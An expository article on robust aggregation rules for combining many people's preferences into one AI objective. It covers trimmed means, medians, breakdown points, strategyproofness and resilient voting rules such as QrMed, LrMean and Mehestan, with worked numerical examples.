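# Robust statistics for combining many people's preferences into one AI objective

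## Many preferences, one objective, and what makes a person extreme

Robust statistics studies how to draw sound conclusions when some of the data are bad. Its best-known tools are simple, such as the median or an average that leaves out the highest and lowest values. Developers of AI systems face a related problem when they train a system on the judgments of many people, because people disagree and the system can pursue only one objective. The developers need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns everyone's reported preferences (the preference profile) into one collective score, ranking or objective. The obvious rule is the average, but one person who reports a large enough number can move it as far as they like. Statisticians have long known how to limit such influence, but they developed their methods mainly for measurements, and preferences differ from measurements in ways that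 affect who gets left out.

### Scores, vectors, rankings and comparisons

The form in which people state their preferences affects how extreme a single report can be. A score assigns a number to an outcome, and an open scale has no largest number. A preference vector is a list of numbers showing how much a person cares about each feature of an outcome. Someone judging a chatbot's answers might put 5 on accuracy, 2 on politeness and 1 on brevity, but they could also write 500 instead of 5. A ranking puts the outcomes in order without recording how strongly the person prefers one to another. The Borda count, one of the voting rules described in Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation*, combines rankings by assigning points to each position. On a ballot with *m* outcomes, the top one earns *m* − 1 points, the next *m* − 2, and so on down to zero, so no voter can give any outcome more than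 *m* − 1 points, however strongly they feel.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow identified a limit on rules that ignore the intensity of people's preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) lists his conditions. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings, produce a complete and transitive collective ranking, follow unanimous preferences, and order A and B based only on how people order A and B. With three or more outcomes, the only rules that meet all the conditions are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's preferences always prevail. The Borda count avoids dictatorship by giving up the last condition, so the collective order of A and B can change because somebody moved C in their ranking.

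A pairwise comparison requires less of a person than any of these, because they only have to say which of two outcomes is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a central method for training language models on human preferences, uses such comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on answers that people wrote. Labelers, the people whose comparisons or ratings serve as training data, then compare pairs of model answers to the same prompt, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. The developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each answer a score. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

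The link between comparisons and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a labeler prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here *r* is the score. A gap of 0 between two scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Developers choose the scores that make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features of the answer, and the fit yields one vector of weights for all the labelers.

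The standard formula, as Liu and colleagues write it, indexes each comparison but not the labeler who made it. Suppose 100 comparisons pit answer A against answer B, and A wins 70 of them. The best-fitting gap between A and B is the logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. The gap is the same whether 100 people wavered between the two answers or 70 people firmly wanted A and 30 firmly wanted B. A labeler who supplies 30 comparisons also counts 30 times as much as a labeler who supplies one. Labelers can't enter an extreme number such as 10,000 in a comparison, so an extreme labeler gains influence here by answering often and always in the same direction.

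RLHF began as a method for learning from one person, but developers now almost always use it to learn from many. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a proof that pooling people's comparisons this way is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. According to Stanford, the equivalence can fail in practice when a pipeline oversamples long or controversial answers, or when different groups of labelers judge different pairs. Either way, a developer who pools comparisons has adopted some voting rule, perhaps without intending to.

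### Why a weighted sum is the usual starting point

Averaging is convenient, and there is also a theoretical argument for it. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi conceded that the naive idea of social welfare as a sum of individual utilities had not withstood its critics. His aggregation theorem gave a different argument for using the sum.

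The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the exact conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Each person's ordering of risky prospects and the collective ordering must all obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk. The collective ordering must also satisfy a Pareto condition: a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and strictly better overall if it is also strictly better for someone. If these conditions hold, the collective must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities, with weights that don't change from one outcome to the next. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also requires that everyone hold the same beliefs about how likely the outcomes are.

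The theorem uses "utility" in a narrow sense. If a person is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, the utility of B is halfway between the other two. This fixes the relative distances between one person's utilities, but it doesn't give people a common unit, because multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten describes the same preferences. So, as *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out, the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale itself has meaning. Harsanyi defended equal weights separately, by asking what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being any member of society. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that a sum of such utilities need not be a sum of well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" never had a precise enough quantitative meaning for the two to differ,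 and regards the dispute as largely semantic. The lack of a common unit is the bigger problem for identifying extreme people, since someone who reports 10,000 may have ordinary preferences and a different idea of the scale.

A rule that limits influence by dropping whoever is extreme does not have fixed weights, so it must break one of the theorem's conditions. Suppose four people rate two outcomes identically, while a fifth gives the first a utility of 100 and the second 10,000. The second is better for one person and worse for nobody, so the Pareto condition ranks it higher, but the median ranks the two equally. Relaxing the Pareto condition slightly does not help much. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a collective maximises expected utility and violates the condition only slightly, its utility is still close to a weighted sum.

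### Five reports and four rules

Suppose five people score an outcome. The first four give it 4, 5, 5 and 6, and the fifth gives it 5, 100 or 10,000.

The mean is the sum of the reports divided by their number. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the reports from each end, highest and lowest, and averages the rest. Here a share of one fifth removes one report from each end. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, call this version the Olympic mean, after its use in sports such as figure skating. The interquartile mean, which drops a quarter of the reports at each end, has been used to compute interest-rate benchmarks such as LIBOR. A clipped mean keeps every report but moves any report beyond a limit to that limit, with limits here of 0 and 10. The median is the middle report when all the reports are sorted.

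| Rule | Fifth report is 5 | Fifth report is 100 | Fifth report is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 24 | 2,004 |
| Trimmed mean (one report dropped at each end) | 5 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Clipped mean (limits 0 and 10) | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The trimmed mean is 5.33 when the fifth report is 100 because it drops the 4 and the 100 and keeps the 6. When everyone is moderate, it drops the 4 and the 6. A person whose report is dropped can therefore still shift the average, because their report affects which others are kept. The clipped mean depends on where its limits are set. With an upper limit of 20, the last two results in its row would be 8.

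Dietrich and List (2026) explain in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the mean minimises the total squared distance to the reports, while the median minimises the total unsquared distance. Squaring gives a remote report its pull on the mean, since a report 95 points away adds 9,025 to the squared total but only 95 to the unsquared one.

Statisticians summarise this kind of resistance with the breakdown point, the smallest share of reports that, if changed, can push the result arbitrarily far. For the mean of five reports it is one fifth, because one person is enough. For the trimmed mean in the table it is two fifths, because if two people report 10,000, trimming removes only one of those reports. For the median it is three fifths. In a pool of 1,001 people, it takes one person to break the mean, 101 to break a trimmed mean that drops 100 reports at each end, and 501 to break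 the median. The clipped mean has no breakdown point in this sense, because nobody can push it past its limits. With *n* people and limits of 0 and 10, each person can move it by at most 10/*n*.

A high breakdown point rules out unlimited damage, but smaller damage is still possible. If two of the five people had reported 100 and the others 4, 5 and 6, the median would have been 6, one point above the median of those three alone.

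Francis Galton, the English statistician who championed the median, made the political case against the mean in *One Vote, One Value* (Galton, 1907), a letter to *Nature*. He wrote that the average gives "voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". His examples included a jury deciding damages. His biographer Karl Pearson, who quotes the remark in *Statistical Investigations*, agreed that an average lets crankiness swamp reasonable judgment.

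### Four people who send the same number

The word "crank" lumps together four different kinds of people. Suppose the fifth report is 100. The sender may have been careless, either typing an extra zero after 10 or no longer reading the answers after hours of labeling. The sender may have been malicious, wanting to spoil the result or steer it for some outside purpose. The sender may also have been exaggerating. Someone who sincerely thinks the outcome deserves 24 could report 100 to bring the mean to exactly 24, because the other four scores add up to 20. Louis and colleagues illustrate this motive with an office thermostat set to the mean of everyone's requests, where workers might ask for more heat or more cold than they want. Finally, the sender may be a sincere dissenter who means 100.

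These people call for different treatment. We would ask the careless person again, or drop their report without wronging anybody. We would drop the malicious report. The exaggerator has a real preference, and the remedy is a rule that gives them no reason to inflate it. Under the median in this example, reporting 100 has the same effect as reporting 24. Dropping the dissenter's report discards a preference that somebody holds. A rule whose only input is the five scores cannot distinguish these cases, so the trimmed mean treats all four people identically.

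One person can also fit more than one type. Under a mean, a sincere dissenter has the strongest motive to exaggerate, because their honest report lies furthest from the result. More data alone does not settle the matter. Stanford proposes weighting labels by their estimated quality or consistency as one remedy for tired or strategic labelers. This reduces the influence of careless labelers if consistency means giving the same answer to the same question twice, but if it means agreeing with other labelers, dissenters lose influence too. Whether any method can reliably tell dissenters from attackers is a harder question.

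### Errors about a fact and differences in preference

Classical robust statistics assumes that there is a true value and that most observations scatter around it, while a minority come from mistakes, faulty instruments or fraud. A rule is good if its estimate is close to the true value despite that minority. A second assumption, usually unstated, is that the process generating the sample is independent of the estimation. Louis and colleagues observe that this is typically true of statistical samples. People with a stake in the result, however, may change the preferences they report because they know their answers will be averaged.

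Galton's most famous data set fits the classical picture well. At a livestock show in the west of England, visitors paid sixpence each to guess the weight of an ox after slaughter and dressing. Dietrich and List use the case to show the strength of the median, because a few guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have moved it. Kenneth Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the archive and found that the mean had done better. Galton had published a median of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198, but both figures were slightly wrong. The correct median of the 787 usable entries was 1,208 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,197, the same as the mean guess. Trimming the guesses equally at both ends moves the estimate from the mean towards the median, which increases the error. One data set cannot show which rule is better in general, and Galton had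 already discarded 13 defective or illegible cards and thought that the fee had deterred practical jokers. The remaining guesses stretched further below the true weight than above it, and the low guesses, which a median discounts, helped to offset the rest.

No such check exists when people score how blunt a chatbot should be. There may be no correct level of bluntness apart from what those people want, in which case the dissenter's score is part of what the rule is supposed to summarise. If the rule drops that score, it summarises a different group, and that choice needs a moral justification as well as a statistical one.

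One defence of the median doesn't require a true value. Dietrich and List note that, with an odd number of people, the median is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another majority considers not too low. Galton (1907) relied on the same point in his reply to a reader who preferred the mean, insisting that the verdict of a ballot must be the median because a majority condemns every other estimate in advance. This argument is about votes, and it applies to the jury's damages as much as to the ox. But the median doesn't account for how much each person cares, so four people who barely care can outvote one who cares enormously. A weighted sum is meant to count that difference.

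Training data for AI systems contain both kinds of question. The running example in Liu and colleagues comes from PRISM, a data set of human feedback on several language models' answers. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model named Jacob Zuma and another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and the labeler preferred the second answer. A labeler who chose Zuma would have made a mistake, and classical methods suit that case. Choices about tone or length have no correct answer.

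Judgments about harm fall somewhere between, and they conflict with the classical picture in another way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers a case where most labelers are insensitive to some form of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes. The few who recognise the tropes look like outliers, but the people most affected by a harm are often better informed about it. If there is a fact about whether the text is harmful, trimming the extremes would discard the accurate reports and keep the mistaken ones.

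## Proofs about single scores: trimmed means, medians and capped influence

When each person reports a single number, short proofs show how much damage bad reports can do under each rule, how much precision is lost by protecting against them, and who can gain by misreporting.

### How many bad reports a rule can withstand

When *n* reports are combined by taking their mean, raising one report by *n* × *d* raises the result by *d*, however large *d* is. One bad report can therefore move the result by any amount, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as the number of reports grows.

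Suppose a trimmed mean drops *k* reports at each end, and at most *k* reports are bad. If a bad report above every honest report survived the trimming, the *k* reports dropped from the top would be at least as high, so they would be bad too. That would make at least *k* + 1 bad reports, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works at the bottom, so every surviving report lies within the range of the honest ones, and so does their average. With *k* + 1 bad reports, the average can be moved arbitrarily far. If all of them equal some huge number *M*, one survives and adds *M*/(*n* − 2*k*) to the average. The breakdown point is therefore (*k* + 1)/*n*, which in a large pool is close to the share trimmed at each end.

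The median is a trimmed mean that drops everything except the middle report. When *n* is odd, *k* is (*n* − 1)/2 and the breakdown point is (*n* + 1)/(2*n*), which approaches one half as *n* grows. *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir, 2023) gives the breakdown points for large pools as 0 for the mean, the trimmed share for the trimmed mean and 0.5 for the median.

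One half is also the ceiling for any rule whose result shifts by the same amount as the reports when everyone adds the same number. Suppose half the pool reports 5 and half reports 1,000,005. If changing half the reports could never move the result far, the result would have to be near 5, its value when everybody reports 5. By the same reasoning, it would also have to be near 1,000,005, and it can't be near both. The clipped mean can exceed this ceiling only because its limits stay fixed when everyone's reports shift.

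### What robustness costs in precision

Suppose the labelers are a random sample from a larger population, and the developer wants to know where the centre of that population lies. The mean of *n* reports has variance σ²/*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of the population. In a large sample, the variance of the median is approximately

$$\frac{1}{4 n f^2}$$

where *f* is the density of the population at its median. The more densely people crowd around the middle, the more precisely the middle report locates it. For a normal distribution, *f* is 1/(σ√(2π)), which makes the variance πσ²/(2*n*). The mean's variance is 2/π of that, about 64%. A developer who uses the median therefore needs about 157 labelers to match the precision of a mean over 100.

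Light trimming requires far fewer extra labelers. According to Schroth and colleagues, dropping 6.88% of the reports at each end keeps 95% of the mean's efficiency when the data are normal, so about 105 labelers with trimming give the same precision as 100 with the ordinary mean. But this rule is robust only if no more than about 7% of all reports are bad.

The median has lower variance than the mean when reports far from the center are common. For a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak, the same formula gives the median half the variance of the mean. The Cauchy distribution has tails so heavy that the mean of a thousand reports varies as widely as a single report, while the variance of the median still shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

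All these comparisons assume a symmetric population, whose mean and median are equal. They also concern only sampling error. If the pool already contains everyone whose preferences count, as when all the members of a cooperative vote on how formal its assistant should be, there is no sampling error, so the 64% figure is not a reason to avoid the median.

### Why exaggeration does not help under a median

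A person has single-peaked preferences if they have one ideal value and like a result less the further it is from that value in either direction. An aggregation rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The median is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose the result is 5 and your ideal is 24. Any report of 5 or more leaves the median at 5, and a report below 5 can only lower it, further from what you want. The same reasoning applies in reverse if your ideal is below the result, and if the result is already your ideal, you have nothing to gain.

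In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified the other rules with this property. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises his theorem: for single-peaked preferences, the strategyproof rules are exactly the generalized medians. In the version that treats everyone alike, the designer adds fictitious voters called phantoms, fixes their reports in advance, and takes the median of all the reports, real and fictitious. The argument about 5 and 24 still holds because the phantoms' reports don't change in response to anyone else's.

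Phantoms let a designer choose among different rules. Suppose five people report on a scale from 0 to 10 and the designer adds four phantoms. Two phantoms at 0 and two at 10 cancel out and leave the ordinary median. Four phantoms at 0 produce the lowest of the five reports, and four at 10 produce the highest. With all four at 5, the result stays at 5 unless all five reports are above 5 or all five are below it, which suits a default that should change only by unanimous consent.

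The mean is not on Moulin's list, and Li and colleagues work out what happens when everyone misreports to their own advantage. They look for equilibria, where nobody can do better by changing only their own report. If reports must fall between two limits and everyone wants a different result, at most one person reports a value between the limits in equilibrium, and everyone else reports a limit. Suppose five people want 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. Honest reports give a mean of 8, but the person who wants 6 would then do better by reporting 0. In equilibrium, the five report 0, 5, 10, 10 and 10, and the person who wants 7 gets a mean of exactly 7 by reporting 5.

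A generalized median with phantoms at 2, 4, 6 and 8 would also have produced 7 from honest reports. When people with equal weights exaggerate strategically under a bounded mean, the final result always matches that of a median with evenly spaced phantoms. If everyone is fully strategic, the developer therefore gets a median's result anyway, but the reports no longer show what people want. Clipping has the same weakness, since the limits become the obvious scores to report when exaggerating.

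Li and colleagues describe the trimmed mean as a patch that practitioners apply to the mean when stakes are high. It limits the damage from exaggerated reports, but people can still gain by exaggerating. Suppose four people report 4, 5, 5 and 6, a fifth wants the result to be 5.3, and the rule drops the highest and lowest reports before averaging. If the fifth person reports honestly, the result is (5 + 5 + 5.3)/3 = 5.1. If they report 6 or higher, it is (5 + 5 + 6)/3 = 5.33, which is much closer to what they want. It would take experiments to find out how often people notice such opportunities.

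A policymaker may reasonably prefer the mean despite the risk that people will exaggerate. It is statistically precise, and it gives people at the extremes more influence than a median does. It is also easier to explain. A public body that used a median would have to defend ignoring how far each report was from the result, and if it added phantom voters, it would have to explain why it counted votes that no real person cast.

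### When only a few people score each item

A breakdown point is a share of the scores in a pool, so it is reassuring only when the pool is large. On a platform with millions of videos, or in a data set with millions of chatbot answers, most items get a handful of scores and some get none from an honest user. If three accounts have scored a video and one person runs two of them, that person controls the median. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) addresses this case. As evidence that attackers have plenty of accounts, it cites a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years.

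They ask for a guarantee that doesn't depend on how many other people took part. Write *V* for the score of an item and *F* for any group of voters, each with a voting weight *w*. A rule is Lipschitz resilient with constant *L* if, whatever everyone reports,

$$\left| V(\text{everyone}) - V(\text{everyone except } F) \right| \le L \sum_{f \in F} w_f$$

Ten people with one vote each can move any score by at most 10*L*. The designer chooses *L*, and a smaller value gives more protection. The limit applies to each account, so someone with 700 accounts gets 700 times as much influence unless the platform gives unverified accounts less weight.

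The mean fails this test on an open scale, because a single voter can get any result they like by choosing the right score to report. Limiting the scale to 0 to 10, for example, doesn't solve the problem. The only person to rate a video can still set its score to 10, and the mean has no setting the designer could adjust to reduce this influence.

The median also fails, even in a large pool. Suppose 500 people give an item 0 and another 500 give it 100. Any value in between is a median, and Allouah and colleagues break such ties by taking the value nearest to zero, so the score is 0. One more voter who reports 100 makes it 100. The jump equals the gap between the two camps, which can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed *L* can bound it. Trimmed means fail on the same example, since an extra report shifts the average by roughly half the gap divided by the number of reports kept. A rule can therefore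 have the highest possible breakdown point and still let one person change the result by a large amount when opinion is polarized.

### The quadratically regularized median

The first remedy in *Robust Sparse Voting* adds one term to the sum of distances that an ordinary median minimises. The quadratically regularized median, or QrMed, is the value *z* that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - x_n|$$

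where *x*ₙ is the report of person *n* and everyone has one vote. It may help to picture *z* as a marker on a line. Each report pulls the marker with a force of 1, however far away it lies. The squared term acts as a spring that pulls the marker back towards zero with a force of *z*/*L*. The marker comes to rest where these forces balance.

If *L* is 1 and one voter reports 10, their pull of 1 balances the spring when *z* is 1, so the score is 1. A report of 10,000 would have the same effect. Four voters who report 10 move the score to 4, and ten move it to 10. An eleventh voter who reports 10 changes nothing because the score has already reached 10.

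We can also prove resilience from this picture. Holding the marker one unit further out takes at least 1/*L* of additional force, and ten people can add or remove at most 10 units of force, so they can't move the marker by more than 10*L*. In the polarized pool, the 500 pulls in each direction cancel. With *L* = 1, the additional voter therefore moves the score from 0 to 1, whereas the ordinary median jumped to 100.

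QrMed belongs to Moulin's family. If *k* of the *n* reports lie below the marker and the rest lie above it, the forces balance at *L*(*n* − 2*k*). QrMed is therefore the median of the *n* reports and *n* + 1 phantoms spaced 2*L* apart from −*nL* to *nL*. With one voter and *L* = 1, the phantoms are −1 and 1, so a report of 10 gives a median of 1. For a fixed set of voters with single-peaked preferences, nobody gains by exaggerating about a single item.

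The drawback is a bias towards zero. If 30 people all give an item 50 and *L* is 1, its score is only 30. The bias disappears as votes accumulate, and if at least 50 people all give the item 50, its score is exactly 50. An item that few people have rated stays close to zero, so the designer's choice of zero point matters. Zero could mean "average", "unknown" or "don't recommend", and a new or little-watched video would fare very differently under each.

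### A mean that becomes exact when enough people vote

Like the median, QrMed is insensitive to how far away a report lies, which is a drawback for anyone who wants the mean. The second rule, the Lipschitz-robustified mean or LrMean, returns the mean when enough people vote. It is a clipped mean, with the permitted interval centred on the reports' QrMed with constant *L*/4. If each of the *n* people has one vote, the interval extends *nL*/4 on either side, so the rule clips less as more people vote.

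Adding one person's report can move the interval's centre by at most *L*/4 and its width on either side by at most *L*/4. With the interval held fixed, the added report moves the average by at most 2/*n* times the width, which is *L*/2. One person's total influence is therefore at most *L*.

If all the reports lie between −Δ and Δ, and at least 8Δ/*L* people vote, LrMean equals the ordinary mean. The centre of the clipping interval then also lies between −Δ and Δ, and the interval extends at least 2Δ on either side, so it contains every report and none is clipped. With reports between −10 and 10 and *L* = 1, 80 voters are always enough. Nobody needs to know Δ in advance to apply the rule.

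The table compares the rules at *L* = 1.

| Reports on one item | Mean | Median | QrMed | LrMean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person gives 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Four people give 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Ten people give 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Twenty people give 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 give 0 and 500 give 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 500 give 0 and 501 give 100 | 50.05 | 100 | 1 | 50.05 |

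LrMean is more cautious than QrMed at first, but in the polarized pool it settles at 50, halfway between the camps, and the additional voter hardly matters. QrMed stays near zero there because zero is the default, although half the people wanted 100. If zero had stood for the other camp's position, the result for the same 1,000 people would have been close to that position instead. Both rules meet the same limit on individual influence, so resilience alone is not a reason to choose one over the other.

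A large group of bad reports still shifts LrMean. Suppose 20 of 100 people report 4, 40 report 5, 20 report 6 and 20 report 10,000. The interval runs from −20 to 30, and LrMean is 10. The mean of the 80 moderate reports is 5, and the ordinary mean of all 100 is 2,004.

### Who is extreme depends on the scale

Every rule so far assumes that a 10 from one person means the same as a 10 from another, but preferences have no common unit. Allouah and colleagues treat two sets of scores as the same preferences if one is a stretched and shifted copy of the other. Their example is peer review, where cautious junior reviewers give a "weak accept" to a paper that others would give a "strong accept", and some reviewers reject almost everything.

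The usual remedy is to normalize each person's scores separately. Min-max normalization rescales them so that the person's lowest score becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1. Standardization subtracts the person's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of their scores. The choice between these methods determines whose scores look extreme.

| Person | Scores for the five items | Last item, raw | Last item, min-max | Last item, standardized |
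|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.79 |
| Ben | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Chloe | 0, 0, 5,000, 5,000, 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.73 |

Chloe is the outlier on the last item in the raw scores. After standardization, the outlier is Ana, who liked only one thing, and after min-max normalization there is no outlier. A trimmed mean would drop a different person in each case, and the mathematics of trimming doesn't determine which normalization is right. Anyone who excludes the extremes has already judged how to compare people's preferences, often without noticing.

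The problem is worse when scores are sparse. Allouah and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions such as equal treatment of all items, no rule that normalizes each person's scores separately and then aggregates item by item can meet a modest requirement called sparse unanimity. This requirement applies when everyone has the same underlying preferences but scores only some of the items, each on their own scale. Any two people must also have scored at least one pair of items in common, with each person giving the two items different scores. Given enough votes, the rule should then recover the shared preferences, up to a stretch and a shift.

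The proof uses an example with no attackers, in which everyone agrees that item 1 is worth 1, item 2 is worth 2, and so on up to a very large number. Each person scores items 1 and 2 and one other item. Min-max normalization gives each person's highest-scored item a 1, so item 3 gets a 1 from everyone who scored it, and item 1,000 does too. The collective scores are then nearly the same for almost every item, and their correlation with the true values approaches zero as the number of items grows. Adding voters doesn't help, because normalization removes the same information from each person's scores.

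### Mehestan: scaling people by comparison with each other

The example also suggests a solution, because everybody scored items 1 and 2. After min-max normalization, the gap between these two items is 0.5 for someone who also scored item 3 and 0.01 for someone who also scored item 101. If the two people agree about items 1 and 2, the second person's scores must be multiplied by 50 to put them on the same scale as the first person's. This factor is correct, since item 101 lies 50 times as far above item 1 as item 3 does.

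The rule that Allouah and colleagues call Mehestan, after an ancient Persian assembly, applies this idea to every pair of voters. It has four steps:

1. It normalizes each person's scores by min-max.
2. For each person, it looks at everyone who scored some of the same pairs of items, compares the size of the gaps, and combines the resulting stretch factors with LrMean.
3. It does the same for shifts, using the average difference between two people's stretched scores on the items they share.
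4. It combines the rescaled scores for each item with QrMed.

In effect, people vote on how to read each other's scores, so a malicious voter who disagrees with you could try to shrink your scale until you look indifferent between everything. A simpler scheme that picks a few well-known items as common reference points is also vulnerable, because accounts with tiny voting weights might change which items it picks. LrMean limits such attacks by capping one person's total effect on the final score at *L*, with at most *L*/7 coming through the stretch factors, 5*L*/7 through the shifts and *L*/7 through the final vote. This cap also makes privacy easier to protect, because random noise in proportion to *L* hides whether any particular person voted.

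Mehestan also satisfies sparse unanimity, but it may need a great many votes to do so. The theorem shows that 8*s*²/*L* votes per item are enough, where *s* is the largest gap between two items in the shared preferences divided by the smallest nonzero gap. If the true values run from 1 to 5 in whole steps, *s* is 4, and the formula gives 128 votes per item at *L* = 1 and 1,280 at *L* = 0.1. Most items on a large platform will never get that many. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the rule may do well with fewer.

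Allouah and colleagues tested this in simulations with 150 voters and 300 items. They drew the true values from a Cauchy distribution, gave each voter a random scale and starting point, and by default gave each voter a 10% chance of scoring any given item. The resilience setting was equivalent to *L* = 0.2. They measured the correlation between the collective scores and the true values, averaged over five runs. Once voters scored 20% of the items, Mehestan recovered the shared preferences almost perfectly, while a median without normalization did poorly even when voters scored half the items. In another test, they hid part of the data, including the highest and lowest scores of ten voters. With 40% of the data hidden, Mehestan's output still correlated 100% with its output on the full data.

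Further runs compared uniform, normal and Cauchy distributions of the true values. Heavier tails made the task harder for every rule. With Cauchy values, min-max normalization combined with a median performed very poorly, probably because a few exceptional items take up most of a voter's normalized scale and squeeze the rest together. Mehestan's performance dropped less. It also dropped less when each voter saw only items from the top 60% or only from the bottom 60%, similar to the biased selection that users of a real platform see.

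The honest voters in these simulations all wanted the same thing, so the tests show that Mehestan can undo differences of scale but give little evidence about how it treats people who really disagree. Tournesol, a public platform for rating videos, uses rules of this family with real users. Allouah and colleagues consider Mehestan unfit for language models, because the alternatives are all the texts a model might produce and any person will have judged only a tiny share of them.

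Resilience extends the unanimity guarantee slightly. If nearly everyone agrees, the few who don't can move each score only slightly, so the rule must approximately recover what the rest want. This doesn't hold for a bare majority. Suppose 60 of 100 people share one set of preferences and 40 share another, and the only ten people who scored some video all belong to the 40. The rule's score for that video will reflect the minority's view, and no other rule can be sure of doing better from the scores alone, because none of the 60 scored it.

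## Proofs about preference vectors and rankings

Preference vectors have no obvious middle, as single scores do, because the median extends to several dimensions in more than one way. These extensions differ on which point is central and on who can gain by misreporting. Rankings raise a different difficulty, since two rankings can't be averaged by adding them and dividing by two.

### Three people with three goals

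Suppose three people each have one unit of weight to divide among accuracy, safety and speed, and each puts all of it on a different goal. Their preference vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median takes the median weight for each goal separately. Each goal gets 0 from two of the three people, so the result is (0, 0, 0). The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to the preference vectors, which here is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

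*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show that the coordinate-wise median can fall outside the range of people's views, meaning the set of all weighted averages of their reports. The geometric median always lies inside that range, because moving any outside point to the nearest point inside brings it closer to every report.

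A committee that followed (0, 0, 0) would spend none of its budget. An AI system with those weights would be indifferent between all outcomes, even if one offered more accuracy, more safety and more speed than another. All three people would prefer the better outcome, so the rule violates the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem. Rescaling the weights to add up to one would not fix this, because any multiple of (0, 0, 0) still adds up to zero.

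The two medians also depend on different choices by the designer. In another example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, three people report (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the coordinate-wise median is (1, 1). If we instead describe each person by the sum of their two weights and the difference between them, the sums are 0, 3 and 3, with a median of 3, and the differences are 0, −1 and 1, with a median of 0. Converting these medians back to the original weights gives (1.5, 1.5). Rotating the axes like this doesn't change the geometric median. Stretching one axis, for example by measuring brevity in words instead of sentences, can change the geometric median but doesn't affect the coordinate-wise median. Statisticians also define the middle in other ways, such as by half-space depth, which favours points that no straight cut can separate from most of the reports.

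### What strategyproofness costs

The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof if everyone wants the result to be as close as possible to their own vector. A person's report on one feature affects only the result for that feature, so the argument for the ordinary median applies to each feature separately.

Few other rules have this property. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) summarises earlier proofs for two dimensions. With an odd number of people, a rule that is strategyproof, treats everyone alike and never picks a point that everybody could improve on must be a coordinate-wise median, although the designer can choose any pair of perpendicular axes. The geometric median meets the last two conditions but isn't a coordinate-wise median, so it can't be strategyproof. With two features and an odd number of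 people, the coordinate-wise median also stays inside the range of people's views, which is why the example above needed three goals.

The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof, but people can end up further from it on average than from the geometric median. Suppose three people report (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), and the distances to it add up to 5. The geometric median is (0, 1), and the distances to it add up to about 4.47. The ratio of these totals is about 1.12, which Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove is the worst possible for three people and two features. They also prove that the worst ratio rises towards 1.41 as the number of people grows.

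For *d* features, the best guarantee used to be the square root of *d*, so with 100 features the total distance might have been ten times the minimum. Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in $\mathbb{R}^d$*, proved that the total distance stays below 1.55 times the minimum for any number of features. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, then showed that, for any group of three or more, no strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike has a better worst case. With four people and at least three features, however, counting one person's report twice lowers the worst ratio to 1.41, compared with at least 1.48 for every ordinary coordinate-wise median. Jia proves that this advantage of unequal treatment disappears in large populations.

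These ratios measure only distance. For the three people with three goals, (0, 0, 0) has a total distance just 22% above the minimum, although it leaves the AI system with no objective.

### One voter, one unit of force

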